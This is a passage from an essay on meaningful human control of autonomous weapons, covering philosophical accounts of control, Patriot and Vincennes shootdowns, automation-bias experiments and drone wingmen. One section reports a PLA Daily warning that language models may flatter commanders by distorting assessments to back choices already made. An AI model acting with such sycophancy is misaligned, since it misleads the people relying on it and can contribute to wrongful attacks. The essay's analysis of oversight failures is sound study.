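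A munition with one warhead can strike only once, however many false matches it makes, but a swarm could act on many of them. Vehicles also arrive unevenly, so a column of families leaving a town could put fifty lookalikes into the small box at once. Before a small search, however, the commander can use a surveillance drone to check whether any civilian vehicles are on those roads, and can then rely on knowledge of the place instead of an average. Nobody can do that for 400 square kilometres over the following ten hours, so the small search gives the commander more control and lowers the risk.

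The calculation also leaves out targets that the software identifies correctly but that it would be unlawful to attack, such as a military truck whose crew is surrendering. A longer search leaves more time for a target's status to change in this way, and for the commander's purpose to change. Article 36 accepted, however, that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land. If lookalikes were 2,000 times rarer in the larger area, the large search would be no more dangerous than the small one.

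The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, working with the ICRC, described the underlying problem as growing distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences (SIPRI 2020). Limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates directly reduce the first two distances. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a U.S. Air University paper, proposes a similar test of meaningful human control based on time, geography and discernment, roughly the weapon's ability to tell objects apart.

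Treaties have previously limited how long some weapons may stay active. UNIDIR cites the 1907 Hague rules on unanchored sea mines and the later CCW rules on anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. UNIDIR also noted that armed forces could get around such limits by reactivating a weapon whenever its time ran out, and that outsiders could hardly check whether a weapon beyond radio range had stopped. Armed forces have also often used weapons in places the weapons were not designed for.

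### Tracking and tracing

Limits of this kind determine how far a person's decision reaches, but not what makes the result that person's doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, used the literature on free will to address that question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help someone cannot respond to a reason he fully accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

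They called the first condition tracking. The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. This depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, an idea they took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would change accordingly, and if there were none, it would not report any. A system that is right only by luck does not meet the condition. They cite an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but somebody noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking wolves.

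Their military example is a Goalkeeper gun system that supposedly classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands war because France, an ally, made that type of missile. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy installed Goalkeeper only after the war, but the logic is sound. A defence that sorts missiles by manufacturer does not track the reason for shooting one down, which is that an enemy has fired it.

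The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The term comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot choose responsibly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let them do the right thing in an emergency, and the designers should make that check possible.

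A system can meet either condition and fail the other. A drone that hunts enemy radars would satisfy tracking if it recognised them in every situation it was likely to meet and broke off its attack whenever civilians came near. Tracing would still fail if the programmers knew the drone's limits but regarded its use as the army's responsibility, while the commander accepted responsibility but had little training and greatly overestimated what the drone could do. Nobody would both understand the drone and feel responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders, and they see a responsibility gap even though nobody means to misuse the weapon.

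A simpler drone might dive on any matching radar signal, with no way for anyone to recall it. The officer who launches it knows exactly how it works, accepts responsibility for it, and has good reason to think no civilians are in the area. An hour later the enemy parks the radar beside a school, and the drone attacks anyway. This case meets the tracing condition, since the officer understood the risk, but it fails the tracking condition because the children's presence is a decisive reason to hold back and nothing in the system can respond to it.

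A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it for an unlawful attack for exactly that reason, meets both of the theory's conditions. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this surprising result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. A treaty that required only human control would therefore leave a deliberate massacre to the existing law on war crimes. This weakness is limited, because prosecutors would have a guilty person to charge.

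Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account gives some support to both sides of an older dispute. Some scholars hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others think it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that procedures alone will make commanders understand a weapon. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it is used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They therefore count training as part of control.

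The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that even the right reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single course of action. Proportionality is an example. Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that nobody can say exactly when expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so two careful commanders could disagree about the same strike without either being unreasonable. A program would still produce one answer, and engineers could not check it against the reasons, because the reasons would also support the opposite answer. This is an argument for having a person make such choices and answer for them. Kozlovski also observes that the theory leaves open, by design, whether a person must "understand" the system's typical behaviour or its inner logic. With software that has learned from data, most commanders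 could probably understand only the typical behaviour.

### Different levels for different weapons

The definitions so far assume one standard for all weapons. In 2019 two Italian scholars, Amoroso and Tamburrini, argued in *Filling the Empty Box* that any such standard will be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government had placed human control at the planning stage, before launch. This can work for a known, fixed target, but it is too loose for a weapon that seeks out targets as they appear, since the conditions that justified the launch may change within minutes. A rule that a person must choose every target would be too strict, because it would outlaw automatic defences against rockets.

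They proposed a set of "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part prescribes one of five levels of control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
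| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| 3 | A program selects and a person must approve | Targets that people chose during planning; weapons that attack people where there are no civilians, such as a South Korean border sentry robot |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS |
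| 5 | A program selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | No example given |

States would have to agree internationally on every exception to the top two levels. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, would count strongly against an exception. The radar-hunting Harpy would therefore fall under the default and need a person to choose each target.

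The default is the most useful part of the scheme, because a state that wants less human control would have to make its case to others first. But the levels, like the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", don't reflect what the operator knows, so the person with the fire button who knows nothing about the target still counts as level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini saw this and added requirements for training against automation bias and for systems that explain their suggestions in terms people can follow. They conceded that engineers could not yet reliably provide such explanations for systems based on machine learning.

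### Is the phrase empty?

The most common complaint is that "meaningful" can mean anything. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to settle the matter. They also found that its supporters disagreed about whether it should add anything to existing law. Some see it as a way of designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the law as it stands. Others want an additional rule that would make a weapon illegal without meaningful human control, even if it never broke any other rule.

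Article 36 replied that any alternative adjective would also need defining. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate" levels of human judgement and the Geneva drafts call for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, but both leave open what is appropriate. The group had always presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure the debate rather than settle it.

There is also a case for leaving the phrase vague on purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments with different positions begin to negotiate and avoids the argument over where automation ends and autonomy begins, which had held up discussion. UNIDIR added that humanitarian law already contains important terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

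That precedent is only partly encouraging. States gave "unnecessary suffering" some content by banning particular weapons, such as exploding bullets in 1868, and the phrase would have achieved less without those bans. Ambiguity helps at the start of a negotiation, but it can do damage in the final text because each government may then apply its own reading. In Britain, a minister had already promised permanent human control while the armed forces' doctrine allowed that an aircraft might lawfully attack with no person deciding. The four elements and the five levels are serious attempts to prevent such contradictions, and they have given the idea some content. But a treaty that adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without any such content would still allow them.

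### Weapons that armed forces already use

A strict definition has the opposite problem, because it may condemn weapons that hardly anyone objects to. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre raised this objection to a minimum standard that some campaigners had proposed in Geneva in 2014. According to UNIDIR, he argued that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail it. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in meaningful control.

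The pilot and the person with the fire button both act on a machine's signal without seeing the target, but the pilot has trained with the radar, knows the rules for that airspace, and can interpret a contact's speed and course. Horowitz and Scharre's own definition reflects this difference. It requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people. It does not separately require that anyone be able to intervene after launch, a requirement many ordinary missiles could not meet.

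Article 36 instead asked states to explain in detail how they control their existing weapons, and to use the answers as a guide for new ones. The sensor-fused shell may be acceptable because it searches a small area for a short time, and an automatic naval gun because almost anything flying at a ship that fast is a missile. Long use does not prove that a weapon is acceptable, as the history of landmines shows. UNIDIR cited Scharre's observation that few countries have chosen to buy weapons like the Harpy, although the technology is fairly accessible. A definition that allowed the Phalanx but cast doubt on the Harpy would therefore be consistent with the practice of most armed forces.

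### Can anyone control a system that is too fast to follow?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that the standard can be met at all, and gives three reasons in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), published on the ICRC's law blog. The first is automation bias, which Schwarz traces to a quick, automatic kind of reasoning that people rely on more as the system gets faster. The second is that systems that learn from data cannot take account of anything nobody has turned into data, and they handle shifting relationships such as friendship and enmity much less well than fixed categories such as chairs and cats. The third is that weapons such as the Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, which leaves an operator hardly any time to intervene. Schwarz accepts that the phrase may be useful in law, but fears that people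 will mistake a legal formula for real moral judgement.

One answer is that people can exercise control in advance. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the same ICRC blog, takes this idea furthest. It argues that because people write the software, a weapon that follows it carries out a decision process people defined, whether or not anyone is watching. On this view, the choice is between a human decision during the attack and one before it. Neither post represents the ICRC's official position.

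The argument is right that software does not take decisions away from people as a mutinous soldier would. But it goes too far if it means that any program that works as intended is under meaningful control, because its programmers cannot have known the circumstances of a particular attack. Article 36 objected that the law requires people to judge a specific target "in the circumstances at the time", and that programming this judgement into a machine abandons it. The post accepts that nobody is exempt from the law and that some attacks need considerable direct human involvement.

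Deciding in advance can therefore answer Schwarz's point about speed only where circumstances are unlikely to change in ways that matter. It works for a ship's missile defences at sea, where little is likely to change in the few seconds before the gun fires. But nobody can decide in the morning which people in a town will be legitimate targets in the afternoon. If a weapon used in the town also acts too fast for anyone to intervene, meaningful human control of it may well be impossible, as Schwarz suspects. Article 36 would then keep the standard and prohibit the weapon.

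## Supervising a machine in seconds: the Patriot shootdowns and later experiments

American crews have supervised the Patriot air-defence system in combat since 1991, and its record is a good test of Schwarz's doubt. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The same crew can be in the loop, in semi-automatic mode, where the battery fires only when an operator authorises the shot, or on the loop, in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it.

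According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers took the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed for the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are easier to confuse. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies which suggested that the software was too "brittle" for automatic use against aircraft, because it handled unusual situations badly. The Army at first told crews to leave the mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to take each step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, without effect.

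### The British Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq and descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the few Iraq was likely to have. This made them so broad that a descending jet could meet them.

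The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

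The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. When the crew sent their own challenge to check the computer's classification, they were largely repeating a test on which it was partly based.

The crew could have held their fire, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if they had. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules. It listed the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, communications, airspace planning and the faulty transponder as contributory factors. U.S. Central Command's investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined, according to American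 Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in place on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a U.S. Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

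The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarised Central Command's findings. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery detected the same object and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the operators at the other sites "increasingly confident" that they were right. The Post wrote that the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

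Hawley describes the last step differently. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. According to the investigation, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better than a deliberate order to fire.

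The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. The Post reports that operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, searching for its target with its own seeker, found White's aircraft instead. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, partly reconciles them by explaining that Patriot radars placed close together could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks", when they followed the same aircraft. Crews had seen false tracks before. A reporter embedded with a battery described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real, in an account preserved in the AI Incident Database.

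The people involved could, in principle, have overruled the system at two points, by leaving the launchers on standby or by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the evidence had been good enough to justify aborting and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

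The standby rule was sensible, but it failed because one command did two things. The attack required a positive action from the director, who took it without knowing that it was an attack. Article 36, in its example of the person with the fire button, assumed that the person knew what the button did.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

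Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one chance of a mistaken attack, the two shootdowns amount to roughly one error in 20,000 chances. An operator who believed that the system was nearly always right about friendly aircraft was therefore correct. But American units carried out only eleven Patriot engagements, so the two shootdowns made up 18% of them. Only this second figure matters to an operator looking at an alert, and it depends on the number of enemy missiles as well as on the software. In a mass missile attack, the same error rate per sortie would have produced a much smaller share of false alerts.

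The board concluded that the Army had prepared for such an attack, with a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it, but had then gone to war in airspace where friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. The board recommended more operator control and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF system, which was known from exercises to perform poorly.

*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon bought software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the product near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. The study argues that boards of inquiry, usually staffed by military operators, tend to examine whoever was at the console when the harm occurred rather than procurement. Its evidence on the Patriot is good, because pilots and crews knew of the identification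 problems before the war. But it does not show that better procurement alone would have prevented the shootdowns, since the Army also chose the training, the operating mode and the rules of engagement.

### The Vincennes, where people misread good data

Giving people more control over a decision does not guarantee a better one. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one operator picked up a military IFF code, possibly from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and announced an F-14 fighter. Another crew member then repeatedly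 reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the captain, busy with the boats, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

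General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought "scenario fulfillment" was a plausible explanation, meaning that people convinced they faced a fighter had rejected data that did not fit. He and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the captain's decision. The chairman placed the main responsibility on Iran and found no culpable conduct on the ship, but suggested having the large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

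*Machine Failing* recounts that an engineer at RCA, the contractor for Aegis, had demanded a similar indicator in the 1970s. Without it, operators had to subtract altitudes taken at different moments themselves during a battle. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a U.S. Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone asking about the old number would have received the other aircraft's altitude. The crew could easily get the wrong answer even though the sensor data were accurate.

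The case is strong evidence that a person at the console can't be relied on to correct mistakes. It gives less support to letting the machine decide, because Aegis was not designed to tell an airliner from a fighter. An automatic system working from the same label, "unidentified assumed hostile", might also have fired.

Similar failures still happen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's inquiry into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missing the other. The IFF system and the network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but the ship's crew believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) lists two later cases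 but does not attribute either to automation. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December.

### What volunteers do with a machine's advice

An inquiry can establish what one crew did, but not how often other people would do the same. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tried to measure this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024. They had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, and gave some of them suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. They then measured whether people changed their answers after the advice. The comparison between human and AI advice matters because taking advice isn't a bias in itself.

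People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to relying on the machine, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and with whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. The middle group is the worrying one for armed forces, because a short introductory course could make a wary recruit overconfident.

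Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers a more drastic choice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. To make the volunteers take the task seriously, they first showed them pictures of civilians and of the destruction after a drone strike. The volunteers then saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image came back without its mark, and they had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and the volunteers could change their minds.

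When the robot disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The results were the same whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike one slightly more than the least humanlike.

The volunteers were not necessarily foolish to listen to the machine. They did not know its advice was random, and they had reason to doubt their memory of an image seen for less than a second. A person who is right 70% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time. But the experiment does show how readily people trust a machine without knowing its record, even when a mistake means killing a civilian. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, because a crew that rarely sees a real missile has little chance to learn how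 often the alerts are wrong.

People can also keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. Many adopted the error, kept making it after the researchers removed the AI, and extended it to ambiguous images on which they had received no such advice. This suggests that switching the software off may not restore the judgement people had before. The finding is relevant to the least tested premise of the Pandora's box argument, that armed forces which depend on software lose the ability to do without it. But the experiments covered a single session with beginners, so they are weak evidence about experienced analysts.

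### From volunteers to trained crews

Soldiers differ from these volunteers in training, selection and responsibility. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and calls its results the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". The West Point group was less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated views of AI, meaning that its trust more closely matched what the system deserved.

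This is the best evidence so far that the results from civilians overstate the danger. It does not show that training made the difference, because the academy selects its students and they may already have known more about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* also points out that decision-support systems carry risks besides automation bias, since senior commanders' choices can lead to harm even if no operator is biased. It suggests experiments with whole teams to test this.

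The Patriot cases support that caution. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, in which they were taught to trust the system. Participants in an experiment also make one decision after another and know that each is coming. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's review, described air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An hour-long laboratory task hardly measures how poorly people stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, or how much time they need to work out what is going on when an alarm comes.

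People in military settings can also openly distrust a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, participants faced ethical dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. Both groups weighed saving more lives against moral rules, but those with the robot often questioned its right to give advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Some agreed with the robot's suggestion but credited their own reasoning.

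These answers seem to contradict Holbrook and colleagues' results, but Holbrook's robot mainly told people what an image showed, while the robot in the field study told them what was right. People may trust a machine about facts but not about morals. If so, a commander could sincerely reject moral advice from software and still attack the wrong vehicle because the software misidentified it as a rocket launcher. The field study also relies on what people wrote about their reasons, and people do not always notice what has influenced them.

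### Software that agrees with the commander

Language models add a problem that the Patriot did not have. In June 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, warned of AI "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper called this a "severe threat" to command decisions. The newspaper traced the tendency to training on human feedback, and feared that a model would leave out alternatives and distort its assessments to support a choice the commander had already made.

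Automation bias, a person's tendency to defer to a machine, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can reinforce each other. For example, a commander who suspects that a building is a headquarters might ask a model about it in a way that reveals the suspicion. The model agrees, and the commander takes its answer as a second opinion. The operators in the F/A-18 case became more confident in much the same way, since each took the others' reports as confirmation.

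As Liu reports it, the warning is based on how the models work, not on a test with officers. Its publication in a military newspaper is still notable, because the Chinese armed forces were then bringing AI into command and intelligence work. Even a commander who distrusts machines could make this error, because the model's answer would sound like the commander's own judgement.

### Refusing to trust a machine that is right

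Psychologists call the opposite error algorithm aversion. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as a preference for human judgement after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, even if the algorithm does better than people on average. In air defence, a crew that wrongly rejects a real alert can leave the people it defends as exposed as if the system had failed. *Machine Failing* describes how a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot failed to intercept it. A timing fault in the software caused that failure, not an operator's distrust.

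After White's death in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that approval, so the decision in effect took the Patriots out of the war. No more missiles came, which he puts down to luck. He also warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

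More suspicion is a poor remedy by itself, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose three crews each face the eleven alerts of 2003, nine for real missiles and two for friendly aircraft.

| Invented crew | Friendly aircraft attacked | Missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 2 | 0 |
| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 1 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Catches half the false alerts, wrongly rejects one real alert in nine | 1 | 1 |

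The second and third crews spare the same number of aircraft, but the second lets through more than four times as many missiles. Crews do better when they can tell a false alert from a real one, and general wariness does not give them that ability.

Sometimes it is best for a person to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from a carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they do, and their corrections make a crash more likely. The example is fair, but launches are nearly identical and the Navy can test the computer over thousands of them, while identifying an unknown aircraft in wartime offers neither advantage.

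### What might help

Hawley's main remedy is to change how crews train. Before 2003, Patriot crews practised fixed drills until they could perform them quickly, which made them as brittle as the software. He wanted them to practise hard cases and learn when to trust the system. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a demonstration of such training with soldiers from an operational unit. The results were positive, but his team ran the project, and success in training does not prove that crews will make fewer mistakes in combat. The Army bought some of the equipment but largely kept its old teaching methods and continued to move people to new posts before they became experts. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

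The results from West Point and the nine countries fit the idea that knowledge helps. But a brief course may be worse than none if a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Showing operators the computer's uncertainty has less direct support. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and nothing told them how broad the computer's criteria were. A display that added "no IFF reply, flight path also fits an aircraft" might have prompted them to wait. Horowitz and Kahn found that people respond to an adviser's described competence, which gives some reason to think so. After the war the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system about its classifications. But the Vincennes crew already had more information than they could handle, and operators can easily miss one more number on the screen.

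A forced delay of a minute would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry expected the computer to change its own classification. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does what the standby rule was meant to do, without a command that means both "prepare" and "fire". But a delay helps only if new information arrives and somebody uses it. In the Gettysburg case, almost five minutes passed after the first report of firing before the strike group's watch officer gave any order to stop. Waiting a minute could also have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

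Independent checks are the most promising remedy in theory. If two radars each report a false missile in one case out of a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will do so in only one case out of ten thousand. If the same interference affects both, they will report one together in close to one case out of a hundred. In the F/A-18 case, the battery crews and command centre staff thought they had independent confirmation, but their agreement probably came from a shared source of error. A useful check must therefore use different evidence, such as a flight plan, a voice call to the pilot or a sensor of another type.

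The people making the check also need to know when it stops working. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was silent, so they could not use the procedures for returning without a working one. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off. Two decades later, the Gettysburg's crew still assumed that their own identification system was working.

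## Human-machine teams and the question of who is responsible

An air-defence crew can give its whole attention to the screen, but the U.S. Air Force now wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets while flying their own aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme has two models so far, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), the service awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026 and wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade. Each model has fired an air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert, and both are due to join an exercise in December 2026.

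The eventual fleet could be much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) mentions a notional plan for 1,000 of these aircraft, two for each of about 500 advanced fighters, at roughly a third of the price of a crewed jet. Officials also suggested training in simulation, which would save money and spare the airframes. But a simulation includes only the failures its programmers thought of, so pilots might learn little about how the real aircraft fails.

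Pilots have only just begun to command such aircraft. Defense One reported in *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) that an F-22 pilot had used a tablet to direct an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, in October 2025. D'Urso (2026) described the first such flight with a CCA, a year later, in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. The pilot gave a single Fury "high-level tactical directives", and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several CCAs had flown together using software from a third company, Shield AI, and had practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see. This is hardly a team yet by the strict standard of Rickli and colleagues, because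 in these descriptions orders pass only from human to machine.

It is less clear who will decide to fire. The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. On the same page, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says they can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if the pilot approves each shot and the software only steers the drone into position and releases the missile. But the parameters might be a block of airspace and a list of hostile aircraft types, and the Air Force might count setting them as the human decision. In that case, the software would select the targets, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

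### Centaurs: the person directs the machine

In 2016 Paul Scharre made the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, the emblem of the optimistic view of human-machine teams. In this view, people supply judgement and flexibility, and machines supply speed, sensors and strength. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on human-machine teaming, quotes Scharre's claim that the best systems "will combine human and machine intelligence". His example was the C-RAM gun, which can fire by itself, although doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement so that it does not hit friendly aircraft.

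A pilot with two drones would be a centaur of this kind. The drones carry extra missiles and sensors into places too dangerous for a crewed aircraft, while the pilot judges whether an unknown contact is hostile and whether to start a fight. An essay published by War on the Rocks describes people in this role as commanding "at the mission level rather than manually performing every task".

The arrangement works if the person knows something that the machine doesn't and has time to use it. A C-RAM operator who knows that a friendly helicopter is about to take off can stop the system from firing on it, but one who sees only the computer's track adds very little. Scharre's term, "centaur," comes from chess, where a person and a program working together once beat either one alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner contributes almost nothing. War is much less orderly than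 chess, which is the best reason to expect centaurs to last longer in war.

### Minotaurs: the machine directs the person

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect the reverse, with software choosing the targets and setting the goals while people do the physical work. They name these teams after the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

Their main reason is technical. Software has become good at tasks that people find hard, such as combining reports from satellites, drones and intercepted signals, while robots are still bad at things a child can do, such as crossing rough ground or handling unfamiliar objects. So it is easier to replace the officer who picks a target than the soldiers who tow, position and load the gun. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way. A program chooses where to store goods to save time, and workers could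 not find them without a handheld device directing them.

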